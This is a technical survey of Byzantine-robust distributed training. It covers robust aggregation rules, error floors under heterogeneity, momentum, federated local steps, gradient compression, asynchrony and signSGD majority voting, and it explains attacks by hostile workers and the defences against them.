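# Byzantine robustness with local updates, gradient compression and asynchrony

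## Byzantine workers, robust aggregation and three ways to make training cheaper

Distributed training spreads the work of fitting a machine-learning model over many computers. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly it performs on the training data. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data, so stochastic gradient descent takes many small steps, each using a noisy estimate from a small random batch.

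In the standard setup, a server holds the model and n workers hold the data. In each round, the server sends out the current model x and each worker replies with a stochastic gradient. The server waits for all n replies, averages them and sets x ← x − γ × average, where γ is the step size. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when some workers send something else, whether because they have stalled, hold skewed data or belong to an attacker. Instead of modelling each fault separately, they let a faulty worker send any vector. Such a worker is called Byzantine, a term from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who cannot trust one another's messages. Of the n workers, b are Byzantine, a fraction δ = b/n, and the server does not know which. The Byzantine workers know the server's rule, can collude and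 may see the honest messages before choosing their own. The server is assumed to be honest.

A single Byzantine worker can set the average to any value. Suppose five honest workers report 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some parameter. Their values sum to 5, so a sixth worker can make the average −10 by sending −65, which brings the total to −60. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the server uses any weighted sum with nonzero weights, one Byzantine worker can make it output any vector.

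Picking the reported vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two. One of the two can send a vector far away, which shifts the mean of all the reports, and the other can report that mean and be selected. To prevent this, Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which scores each vector only by its distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours and so leaves out remote vectors. Other rules generalise the median. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately, the trimmed mean discards the b largest and b smallest values of each parameter before averaging, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the reports.

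### What a robust rule guarantees

A common yardstick for these rules comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. Write w₁, …, wₙ for the messages and A for the server's rule. The honest mean is the average of the n − b honest messages, and the honest spread is their mean squared distance from that average. A is a robust aggregation rule with coefficient κ if, for every set of n vectors and whichever n − b of them are honest,

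‖A(w₁, …, wₙ) − honest mean‖² ≤ κ × honest spread.

The right-hand side contains no Byzantine message. However wild the hostile vectors are, the damage they do in one round depends on how much the honest workers disagree among themselves. If the honest workers agree exactly, the spread is zero and the rule must return their common value. (Some papers state the property through distances between pairs of honest messages, with an error of at most cδ times the mean squared distance. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, give the conversion: cδ is κ/2, up to a factor close to one.)

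No rule can bring κ down to zero. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-line argument for a related definition, and it also applies here. Suppose n − b workers report 0 and b workers report 1. If the zeros are the honest group, their spread is zero and the rule must output 0. But the honest group could also be the b ones and n − 2b of the zeros. Its mean is then b/(n − b), and dividing the squared error by the spread gives b/(n − 2b). The server receives the same messages in both cases, so κ is at least b/(n − 2b) for every rule. With 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, a common test setting, this bound is 4/9. The bound goes to infinity as b approaches n/2, which is why everyone assumes b < n/2.

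### From the inequality to an error floor

Honest messages differ for two reasons. Each worker draws a random batch, so its stochastic gradient scatters around its own true gradient; the variance of this gradient noise is at most σ². And the workers hold different data, so their true gradients differ from the average true gradient ∇f, by at most ζ² in mean square. This is heterogeneity. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, show in a few lines that the expected honest spread is at most σ² + ζ². The mean of a set of points minimises the mean squared distance to them, so measuring from ∇f instead of from the honest mean can only increase the result. The noise has mean zero, so its cross terms with the fixed differences between workers vanish, and the two contributions simply add up. If e denotes the gap between the aggregate and the honest mean, the robustness inequality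 gives

E‖e‖² ≤ κ(σ² + ζ²).

Now follow one step of training. Let f be the average loss of the honest workers, and let the smoothness constant L limit how fast its gradient changes as the model moves. A perfect aggregate would lower the loss by about γ‖∇f‖². The error e can point straight uphill, and in the worst case it eats half of that progress and adds a loss of its own:

expected change in loss ≤ −(γ/2)‖∇f‖² + (γ/2)κ(σ² + ζ²) + terms of order γ²L.

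The loss falls while the squared gradient norm is well above κ(σ² + ζ²), but near that level the Byzantine workers may be able to cancel the progress. Ruan and colleagues sum the inequality over T steps and choose γ proportional to 1/√T. This bounds the average squared gradient norm by a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus an error floor of order κ(σ² + ζ²), which remains however long training runs. The guarantee concerns the gradient because the loss of a neural network is nonconvex, so one can prove only an approach to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Even a run without Byzantine workers need not find the best stationary point.

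A better proof could not remove the floor for the whole class of rules with a given κ, though a particular rule may do better than the worst in the class. Ruan and colleagues constructed a problem, and a rule that satisfies the inequality, in which the rule errs by its full allowance in every round and training stalls at a level of the order of the floor. The part of the floor due to heterogeneity is more fundamental. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, build two training problems with different best models for which a robust rule can return the same aggregate, so any method that works from the aggregate must go wrong on at least one of them. Changing the optimiser does not remove this problem. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, combine robust aggregation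 with Muon, a recent optimiser that reshapes each update matrix before applying it, and their bound still includes an additive heterogeneity term. As they point out, without some limit on heterogeneity, a hostile update is indistinguishable from an honest one computed on unusual data.

An older line of theory proves convergence to a stationary point with no floor. Roberts and Smyth (2022), in *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove it for workers with identically distributed data, but they assume that the aggregate points, on average, within a fixed angle of the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for Krum only when the noise is small compared with the gradient. Close to a stationary point the gradient shrinks and the noise usually does not, so the assumption fails at about the point where the floor would begin.

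### The same attack on two groups of workers

Seven workers each report a value for a single parameter, and the server takes the median. Two workers are Byzantine and send enormous negative numbers. The five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The two Byzantine values rank lowest, so the median, which is the fourth-lowest value, is 0.9. The honest mean is 1.0, so the error is 0.1 and the step is nearly correct.

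In the second group the honest values are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their mean is again 1.0. The same two hostile numbers take the bottom places, so the median, the fourth value from the bottom, is now 0. The error is 1, and the model does not move. The error grew only because the honest spread grew, from 0.02 to 2. In both groups the median was an honest worker's report, but it was the second-lowest honest value rather than the middle one.

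Dividing squared error by spread gives 0.5 in both groups (0.01/0.02 and 1/2). *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines the best possible κ of a rule as the largest value this ratio can take over all sets of messages. For the median with two Byzantine workers out of seven, the honest values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 can give a higher ratio than either group above. The median is 0, the mean 0.6 and the spread 0.24, so the ratio is 1.5. This is the worst case, because two Byzantine workers cannot push the median below the second-lowest honest value. The general formula that Allouah and colleagues proved for the coordinate-wise median, κ = 4(1 + b/(n − 2b))², gives about 11 here. A κ from a theorem is therefore an upper bound on manipulation, and sometimes it is well above the true worst case. Bareilles and colleagues found the same for Krum, lowering a coefficient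 that was supposed to be tight.

Variation among honest workers can make robust aggregation inaccurate even when nobody attacks. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of honest workers who each report +1 or −1 at random. The true mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1. The paper also reports a similar problem in an experiment with handwritten digits, where sixteen honest workers trained on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and so on down. Median-type rules favored the common digits and stopped at 75% accuracy, the share of the two largest classes.

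### Momentum lowers the noise part

Some attacks shift every Byzantine message by an amount small enough to pass for ordinary variation among honest workers, and repeat the shift every round so that the errors accumulate. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if the server uses no information from past rounds, these attacks leave an error of order δσ² even on easy, strongly convex problems.

Their remedy is worker momentum. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients, m ← βm + (1 − β)g, with β just below 1, and sends m instead of the latest gradient g. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients, about ten for β = 0.9. An honest worker's noise is fresh in each round, so it largely cancels, and the variance of what the worker sends falls to about 1 − β times that of a single gradient. A hostile shift in the same direction every round does not cancel, and is easier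 to distinguish from the reduced noise. The older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model, so the step size γ must be small enough that the model changes little over the averaging window. Ruan and colleagues set 1 − β proportional to γ. Longer runs then use smaller steps and wider windows, and the noise term becomes part of the bound that shrinks like 1/√T instead of part of the error floor. The κζ² term remains in the floor because a worker with unusual data has an unusual gradient in every round, which averaging over time cannot remove. The method also requires the same workers to be Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different group could turn hostile each round, a worker's history would be useless and the lower bound would apply to every algorithm.

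Experiments closely match this division. Ruan and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with 17 workers. With large batches and very different data per worker, momentum made almost no difference, and robust training remained noticeably worse than plain averaging. With batches of one image and similar data across workers, robust training without momentum did much worse than averaging, and momentum closed most of the gap. When 4 of the 17 workers were Byzantine and both noise and heterogeneity were high, momentum helped under all three attacks tested but did not match averaging over the honest workers alone.

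The remaining gap can be large. The tests by Allouah and colleagues also had 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, with momentum and with digits divided very unevenly among the workers. Under the most damaging of five attacks, the coordinate-wise median reached 19.5% accuracy, against 98% for averaging without any attack. Replacing each message with the average of its n − b nearest neighbours before taking the median raised the worst case to 75.2%. This step, called nearest neighbor mixing, lowers the other factor in the floor, κ, to the order of δ, but doesn't change how much the workers' data differ.

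### Local steps, compression and asynchrony

All of this assumes that in each round every worker sends one fresh, full-length gradient (or momentum vector) and the server waits for all of them. Large systems rarely run this way because it is slow and expensive. There are three common ways to reduce the time and cost.

With local steps, a worker copies the server's model, makes K updates to its copy, and sends only the difference between the final and initial models. This is the core of federated averaging, the usual method for training on data that stay on their owners' devices. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) analyses its robust version, FedRo. Local steps reduce the number of exchanges because one message covers K gradients. The server can still compare the workers' reports because they all started from the same model. But between reports,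 each worker's copy moves towards the best model for its own data, so the copies drift apart. This drift adds to the spread among honest workers' updates unless the local steps are small enough to limit it, which the analysis of FedRo addresses.

Compression shortens each message. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) puts the bottleneck of distributed training in the traffic between workers and server, above all the gradients. For a model with a billion parameters, a gradient at 32 bits per number takes 4 gigabytes. Take the tiny gradient (3, −1, 0.5, 0.2) to see what the usual compressors do:

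- The sign compressor sends one bit per coordinate, here (+, −, +, +). The billion-parameter gradient shrinks to 125 megabytes, and all the magnitudes are gone.
- Top-k sends the k coordinates of largest magnitude and their positions. Top-1 gives (3, 0, 0, 0).
- Rand-k sends k coordinates chosen at random, scaled up by d/k, where d is the total number of coordinates. Rand-1 gives (12, 0, 0, 0) or (0, −4, 0, 0), or one of two others, each with probability 1/4.

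The four possible outputs of Rand-1 average to the original vector, so Rand-k is unbiased, but it adds variance. An unbiased compressor has variance factor ω if its expected squared error is at most ω times the squared length of the input. For Rand-k, the factor is d/k − 1. Top-k is biased but contractive, which means its squared error is never more than a fixed share of the input's squared length. For Top-k, that share is 1 − k/d. The bare sign vector is neither unbiased nor contractive.

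Compression can make honest workers' messages differ even when their gradients are identical. Suppose all honest workers hold the same data and compute the same exact gradient v. Without compression, their spread is zero and a robust rule makes no error. If each applies Rand-k with its own random choice of coordinates, the messages scatter around v with variance ω‖v‖², where ω = 99 if 1% of the coordinates are kept. Top-k adds no spread in this extreme case, since equal gradients have the same largest coordinates. Ruan and colleagues also treat honest differences that grow with the gradient, adding a term B²‖∇f‖² to ζ². This divides their error floor by 1 − κB², so the theory gives no guarantee once κB² reaches 1. In the Rand-k example, ω corresponds to B², and with 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, κω is at least 44. Careless compression can therefore remove the guarantee as well as raise the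 floor. Methods such as Byz-VR-MARINA avoid this by compressing changes in the gradient, which become small as training settles.

In synchronous training, every worker waits for the slowest one in each round. Asynchronous training avoids this wait. In asynchronous stochastic gradient descent, as *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives and sends that worker the new model, and the worker starts again at once. If two workers need one second per gradient and a third needs ten, they deliver 21 gradients in ten seconds, compared with 3 in synchronous training. However, the slow worker's gradient was computed on a model that the server has since updated about twenty times. The staleness τ of a gradient is the number of server updates between the worker's receipt of the model and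 the arrival of its gradient.

Staleness adds to the disagreement among honest workers, because two workers with the same data report different gradients if they started from different models. A more serious problem is that the server now has only one report to work with instead of a set. The robustness inequality requires b < n/2, so with n = 1 it can hold only if b = 0. Taking a median doesn't help, since the median of a single report is the report itself.

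Asynchronous training also loses the guarantee of one report per worker per round. A Byzantine worker does not have to compute anything, so it can report as fast as the network allows. If one joins the three workers above and sends 100 invented vectors in the same ten seconds, it is one of four workers but supplies 100 of the 121 updates. Otsuka and colleagues call this flooding. It makes the fraction δ = b/n nearly meaningless as a measure of the attacker's influence. The analysis of the filter Kardam proves that no filter can compensate for flooding without some limit on reports.

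Each of these methods either enlarges the spread among honest workers or removes the comparison between workers altogether. If the spread grows, the inequality still applies, so one can calculate how much the floor rises and look for ways to shrink the spread again. If there is no comparison, the inequality no longer applies because there is no spread for κ to multiply. The server must then wait until it has several reports to compare, or check a lone report against something else, such as the worker's earlier gradients or a small trusted dataset.

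## FedRo and many local steps between reports

In FedRo, the robust version of federated averaging, the server hears from only some of the workers in each round, since a system of phones may have far more workers than it can contact at once. Allouah and colleagues define a round as follows:

1. The server picks n̂ of the n workers at random and sends them the current model x.
2. Each honest worker in the sample copies x and takes K steps on its copy, y ← y − γc g. It computes each stochastic gradient g on fresh data at the copy's current position. γc is the client step size.
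3. The worker sends the difference u = y − x between its final copy and the model it received. A Byzantine worker sends any vector.
4. The server applies a robust rule A that tolerates up to b̂ Byzantine reports, and sets x ← x + γs A(u₁, …, uₙ̂). γs is the server step size.

With K = 1 and every worker in the sample, this is the robust training of the previous section. The client step size controls how far the copies drift apart, and the product Kγcγs controls how far the shared model moves in a round.

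Drift can make training settle on the wrong model even when every worker is honest. Suppose two workers fit a single parameter. Worker A's loss is ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Worker B's loss is 2(x + 1)², which is lowest at −1 and four times as steep. Their average loss is lowest at −0.6. If both workers train all the way to their own best models, A ends at 1 and B at −1 wherever they started, so the server's average is 0 in every round instead of −0.6. If the steps are small, each worker's difference is nearly −Kγc times its gradient at the shared model, and averaging the differences leads to −0.6.

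### The convergence bound

Let Δ₀ be the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, and let r = 1 − (n̂ − b̂)/(n − b), roughly the share of honest workers that a round leaves out. Allouah and colleagues require γc ≤ 1/(16LK) and γcγs ≤ 1/(36LK). If no sample contains more than b̂ Byzantine workers, the squared gradient norm, averaged over T rounds, is then at most

5Δ₀/(TKγcγs)
+ (20LKγcγs/n̂) × (σ²/K + 6rζ²)
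+ (10/3)γc²L²(K − 1) × (σ² + 4Kζ²)
+ 165κ(σ²/K + 6ζ²).

The first line is the usual error from starting far from a good model, and the second comes from gradient noise and sampling only some workers. The third line is the drift term, which is zero for K = 1 and proportional to γc². With γs = 1 and a client step size that shrinks suitably as T grows, the first two lines shrink at a rate of 1/√(n̂T) or faster, and the drift term shrinks at a rate of T^(−2/3). Without Byzantine workers, this is the standard rate of federated averaging.

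The last line contains neither T nor a step size, so it is the error floor. For a rule such as the trimmed mean, κ is of order b̂/n̂ when b̂ is well below half of n̂, so the floor is of order (b̂/n̂)(σ²/K + ζ²).

The noise part of the floor falls with K because a report, divided by −Kγc, is the average of the K stochastic gradients that the worker computed. As with momentum, averaging mostly cancels the noise but not the effect of unusual data. Allouah and colleagues bound the spread of the honest copies after K steps by 3γc²Kσ² + 18γc²K²ζ². The noise term grows with K, like the squared distance of a random walk, while the heterogeneity term grows with K² because unusual data shift a copy in the same direction at every step. Dividing by (Kγc)² to return to the scale of gradients gives 3σ²/K + 18ζ².

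This works only if the client step size γc is small, because after the first step the workers compute gradients at different models. If two workers' gradients differ by ζ, their models are about γcKζ apart after K steps. By L-smoothness, this distance adds at most LγcKζ to the difference between their gradients, and the condition on γc keeps that addition below ζ/16.

If σ² = 16, ζ² = 1 and b̂/n̂ = 0.2, the floor without constants is 0.2 × (16 + 1) = 3.4 at K = 1 and 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 0.4 at K = 16. More local steps cannot bring it below 0.2, the part due to heterogeneity. The improvement is smaller with the constants included, because the theorem multiplies ζ² by 6. The sum in parentheses then falls from 22 to 7, about threefold instead of more than eightfold.

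A worker could lower the noise just as much without local steps by using a larger batch, averaging K gradients at the model it received. This also gives a noise variance of σ²/K and takes the same computation, but it causes no drift. The theorem therefore shows that local steps need not raise the floor, contrary to what earlier theory suggested, but it doesn't show that they are more robust than large batches.

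FedRo does not use worker momentum, because a worker that the server rarely samples has only old gradients to average. Momentum could in principle remove the noise part, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether another method could close this gap.

### Why an earlier bound grew with K

Data and Diggavi (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data*, analysed nearly the same algorithm and obtained a residual error that grows like K(σ² + ζ²). Their server uses one particular robust rule, a filter from high-dimensional statistics. Byzantine reports that shift the mean noticeably also increase the variance of the reports in some direction. The filter finds the direction of greatest variance, reduces the weight of reports that lie far out along it, and repeats until the remaining variance is small. A coordinate-wise median can miss a shift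 that is small in every coordinate, and its error can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, build on similar filters for this reason.

The different dependence on K comes from two steps in the proofs, the first of which bounds the noise in a sum of K gradients. Data and Diggavi bound its variance by K²σ² (for batches of one example), which allows for all K errors pointing the same way. The corresponding term for FedRo is of order Kσ², because fresh noise at each step mostly cancels. The heterogeneity term is of order K²ζ² in both.

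The second step compares the error with training progress. FedRo's proof treats the whole round as one step of size Kγcγs, so it divides the squared error by K², leaving σ²/K and ζ². Data and Diggavi track each local step separately, and their final bound divides by only K, leaving Kσ² and Kζ².

Their bound also contains the terms 11Kσ² and 36Kζ², which are not multiplied by the fraction of Byzantine workers, so an error remains even when every worker is honest. The error also depends on K when gradients are exact. An earlier version, *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020), treats this case (σ = 0) separately and still has an error of order Kζ².

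The assumptions differ as well:

| | Data and Diggavi | Allouah and colleagues (FedRo) |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine share of a sample | below one third in every round, by assumption | below one half, with high probability if the sample is large enough |
| Heterogeneity | a limit for every single worker | a limit on the average over honest workers |
| Smoothness | of the average loss only | of every honest worker's loss |
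| Server's rule | one filter | any robust rule with coefficient κ |
| Step size | fixed at 1/(8KL) | shrinks for longer training |

FedRo assumes less than Data and Diggavi do, except about smoothness. Data and Diggavi's noise term also grows with the number of parameters. In their experiment, with 19,885 parameters and 200 workers, this adds a factor of about 150.

A bound that grows with K doesn't prove that the algorithm gets worse with K, and the experiment showed no sign of a breakdown. It used a small network trained on handwritten digits, with K = 7 and 200 workers, 25 of them Byzantine. Each worker's images were 80% one digit and 10% each of two others. The filter did better than the median, the trimmed mean and Krum under all six attacks.

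### How many workers to sample

If a sample contains more than b̂ Byzantine workers, they may control the output of the robust rule, and one such round can undo all earlier training. Sampling only one worker per round doesn't work, because with 10% Byzantine workers, the chance of drawing an honest one 1,000 times in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶.

Larger samples are safer because their Byzantine share stays closer to the overall share. Write β = b/n for the overall share and α = b̂/n̂ for the share that the rule tolerates. Allouah and colleagues show that the chance of exceeding α in one round is at most exp(−n̂D), where

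D = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)).

Adding up this chance over T rounds shows that sampling n̂ ≥ ln(T/(1 − p))/D workers per round is enough for confidence p. Suppose 10% of all workers are Byzantine, the rule tolerates 30% per sample, and the target is 99% confidence over 1,000 rounds. Then D is about 0.154 and ln(100,000) is about 11.5, so about 75 workers per round are enough. This number does not depend on the total number of workers, so it would be the same for a million phones. Ten times as many rounds would raise it only to about 90.

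About 28 workers would be enough to keep an honest majority in every round. But the rule would have to tolerate 13 Byzantine reports out of 28, and the lower bound on κ from the previous section, b̂/(n̂ − 2b̂), would rise from 0.75 to 6.5. The training guarantee would still hold, but with a much higher floor.

### Rounds with a Byzantine majority

Some systems cannot sample that many workers. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) limit what Byzantine workers can do in rounds where they are the majority. The server keeps a running estimate of the gradient, and in most rounds the sampled workers report only how much their gradients changed between the last two models. If the losses are L-smooth, an honest worker's exact gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model just moved. The server can therefore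 clip each reported change, shortening it to a small multiple of that bound if it is longer, and lose little honest information. Clipping limits how far the estimate moves even if every sampled worker is Byzantine.

In each round, with probability p, workers compute exact gradients on all their data to correct the errors that have accumulated. This gives an error floor of order δζ²/p. Allouah and colleagues object that p must be small to keep these full-gradient rounds from dominating the computation. If a worker normally uses batches of 32 out of 3,200 examples, p would be around 0.01 and the floor a hundred times higher than with p = 1.

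Malinovsky and colleagues demonstrated the danger with 15 honest and 5 Byzantine workers, of whom the server sampled four per round. All workers had the same data, which is the easiest case for a robust rule. The Byzantine workers behaved honestly unless they made up a majority of the sample, in which case they sent a vector that pushed the model back to its starting point. Such a majority, three or more of the four, occurs in only about 3% of samples. These rounds still kept training stuck at the start unless the method used clipping, which let it converge to the exact solution. In further tests with a neural network, the method with clipping never did worse than without it, although the momentum variant tested has no convergence proof.

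Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, prevent the majority from arising in the first place. In their method, DeMoA, the server stores a momentum vector for every worker and applies the robust rule to all n vectors in each round. If 20% of all workers are Byzantine, then 20% of the vectors are hostile, whichever workers the server samples. Let q be the probability of sampling a worker and α the weight on its new gradient g. The updates are

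m ← (1 − αq)m + αg for a sampled worker,
m ← (1 − αq)m for the others.

The old momentum shrinks by the same factor whether or not a worker is sampled. If only the sampled workers' momentum shrank, the weight on old gradients would depend on which workers happened to be sampled, which would add variance.

DeMoA's floor is of order δζ² and does not rise when fewer workers take part. However, the server must store one full vector per worker, which takes about 4 terabytes for a million phones and a model with a million parameters. With typical constants, q = 0.1 and α = 1, the theorem also covers only Byzantine shares below about 0.2%. This limit is looser for smaller values of α, which the theorem prescribes for long and noisy runs.

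### Experiments on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10

Allouah and colleagues tested FedRo with 150 workers on two image tasks. They divided FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, unevenly among the workers. They spread CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, uniformly. The server used nearest neighbor mixing followed by the trimmed mean.

The first experiment tested how few workers the server could sample per round. With 30 Byzantine workers and 500 rounds on FEMNIST, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30. Whenever the Byzantine workers in a sample exceeded the tolerated number, they set every model parameter to zero, so even one such round did severe damage. The formula for an honest majority gives a sample of 57 workers at 99% confidence, which appears to be nearly twice as many as needed.

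With 15 Byzantine workers, the same formula gives a sample size of 26 workers for 500 rounds on FEMNIST and 29 for 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10. The rule must tolerate 11 Byzantine reports on FEMNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. Allouah and colleagues kept these sample sizes when they varied the number of local steps from K = 5 to K = 35, with a client step size of 1/K. More local steps improved accuracy against the stronger of four attacks on both tasks.

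This agrees with the theory, but the support is weaker than it looks. A run with K = 35 computes seven times as many gradients as a run with K = 5, so part of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Also, the FEMNIST runs in this experiment had 30 Byzantine workers instead of 15. The server still sampled 26 workers, less than half of the 57 the formula requires, so the guarantee did not cover these runs.

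Otsuka and colleagues tested a harder case of sampling on CIFAR-10, in which each of 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, had a 10% chance of being sampled. A typical round therefore had only two or three reports. Robust federated averaging with a single local step (FedRo with K = 1) collapsed in the first epoch, with or without momentum. Meeting FedRo's condition would have required sampling all 25 workers. DeMoA reached the highest accuracy in most settings but did poorly with some aggregation rules. The clipping method remained stable but was generally less accurate than DeMoA. Each sampled worker computed one gradient per round, so these tests don't show how stored reports would interact with drift.

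### What the server can check in a sum of K steps

If workers reported after each of their K local steps, the server could compare their reports K times, each time at a model they all shared. In FedRo, the server compares reports only once every K steps, and it sees only each worker's final local model. A Byzantine worker can do damage only through its reports, so it has fewer chances to do so, but each report can do more damage.

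Suppose σ² = 16 and ζ² = 1, as before, and the client step size stays the same as K grows. Ignoring constants, the honest spread is proportional to Kσ² + K²ζ², which rises from 17 at K = 1 to 512 at K = 16. A hostile shift hidden within the spread can therefore be about 5.5 times as long (the square root of 512/17). Honest workers who agree on a direction move up to 16 times as far in the same round, so the floor still falls relative to their progress.

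The sum also hides whether a worker's path was plausible. Sixteen steps of length 1 in random directions typically end about 4 from the start, because they partly cancel. A report of length 16 is also possible if all the steps point the same way, so a server that has only the number and length of the steps cannot rule it out. It has to compare the report with those of other workers or set a limit on length.

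An early attack on plain federated averaging used very long reports. In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2020), one worker trains a model with a backdoor, a wrong response to inputs that the attacker chooses, and scales up its report so that the change survives averaging. If the server averages 100 reports and the attacker wants to replace the model x with y, the worker sends 100(y − x). Late in training, the honest workers' differences from x are small and largely cancel, so the new model is close to y after one round.

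A simple norm limit stops this version of the attack. If the server shortens every report to a length of at most λ, each of 100 reports contributes at most λ/100 to the average. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) found that defences like this, which need little computation, are often enough in production settings, where an attacker probably controls only a tiny fraction of devices. If 0.1% of workers are Byzantine and the server samples 100 per round, about nine rounds in ten contain no Byzantine worker. If 20% are Byzantine, as is common in research experiments, their contribution to the average can reach 0.2λ in every round. That may exceed the honest workers' combined progress, in which case a norm limit alone is not enough.

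The finding concerns attacks that try to lower a model's overall accuracy. A backdoor, by contrast, only needs to change the model's behaviour on a few inputs, so an attacker can build it up over many rounds with reports that stay within the limit.

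## signSGD and majority votes on one bit per coordinate

A limit on the length of a report still lets a Byzantine worker spend that whole length on a few parameters. signSGD with majority vote limits each worker's influence on every parameter separately, and the limit comes from the way it compresses messages. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, define a round as follows:

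1. Each worker computes a stochastic gradient and sends only the sign of each coordinate.
2. For each coordinate, the server counts the positive and negative signs and returns the sign with more votes.
3. Every worker moves each parameter by the step size γ against the majority sign.

The reply is as short as the report, so traffic falls by a factor of 32 in both directions compared with 32-bit gradients.

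With plain averaging, a single worker could move the average to −10 by sending −65. Under majority vote, −65 counts as one negative vote, the same as −0.01. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*, showed that the majority sign equals the sign of the coordinate-wise median when the number of workers is odd and the median is not zero. If more than half of the values are positive, the middle one is positive. The server therefore gets the sign of the median, which is a robust rule, without receiving any magnitudes.

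### The theorem and the adversary it covers

Bernstein and colleagues assume that all workers draw from the same data and that each coordinate i has its own smoothness constant Lᵢ and noise variance σᵢ². They also assume that the noise has a single peak and is symmetric around the true gradient, so an honest worker's sign is right at least half the time.

Without this last assumption, the majority vote can have the wrong sign even when every worker is honest. Suppose a stochastic gradient is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 4.1, but on average nine votes in ten are negative, and adding workers makes the wrong result more likely. Bernstein and colleagues plotted the noise of three randomly chosen parameters while training an image network and found it close to symmetric with one peak.

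The theorem covers a restricted attacker, the blind multiplicative adversary. This attacker computes a stochastic gradient as an honest worker would, then multiplies each coordinate by a number it chose before seeing the gradient. It can rescale the gradient, randomise the signs or invert them. Rescaling has no effect on the vote, and inverting every sign does the most damage.

For T rounds with batches of T examples, and with Δ₀ again the gap between the initial and the lowest possible loss, the theorem states

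average E‖∇f‖₁ ≤ (2/√T) × [Σσᵢ / ((1 − 2δ)√n) + √(Δ₀ΣLᵢ)],

where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. Any Byzantine share δ below one half is allowed. The factor 1/(1 − 2δ) raises the noise term by two thirds when 20% of the workers are Byzantine, and sevenfold when three of seven are.

The bound has no error floor because the assumptions remove both of its sources. Identical data make ζ² zero, and batches of T examples reduce the noise variance to σᵢ²/T. Such batches take a lot of computation, since a run of 10,000 rounds needs 10,000 examples per worker in every round.

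### The ImageNet experiments

Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs using seven machines, up to three of which sent inverted signs. The workers voted with the signs of their momentum, a variant of signSGD called Signum. The network still learned with three adversaries (43% of the machines), although training was slightly unstable until the researchers lowered the step size. The paper plots the loss in accuracy but doesn't give a number for it.

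They also compared the vote on CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected vectors. With seven workers, Multi-Krum can be set to tolerate at most two adversaries, and it failed abruptly when there were more. Majority vote's accuracy declined more gradually. Without adversaries, voting cut ImageNet training time by about 25%, but test accuracy was slightly lower.

The adversaries in these tests inverted their own noisy gradients, so they voted correctly whenever their gradient had the wrong sign to begin with. An adversary with access to the true gradient could vote incorrectly every time.

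### Hostile workers that always vote wrong

Suppose 100 workers vote on a coordinate, 20 of them are hostile, and each honest worker sends the correct sign with probability p = 0.6. The 80 honest workers cast 48 correct votes on average. Blind adversaries, who vote correctly with probability 0.4, add 8 more on average. The expected count is then 56 correct votes against 44, and the majority is right about 87% of the time. If the hostile workers know the true sign and all vote against it, the expected count is 48 correct votes against 52, and the majority is right only about 28% of the time.

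In general, the honest workers cast (n − b)p correct votes on average, and these must exceed n/2. Dividing by n gives

(1 − δ)p > 1/2.

With 20% hostile workers, p must be above 0.625. With p = 0.6, the vote tolerates 16 hostile workers out of 100 but not 17.

In *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025) extend the convergence theorem to attackers that collude and know the true gradient, under the same condition on p. They argue that the strongest possible attack is to vote against the true sign on every coordinate.

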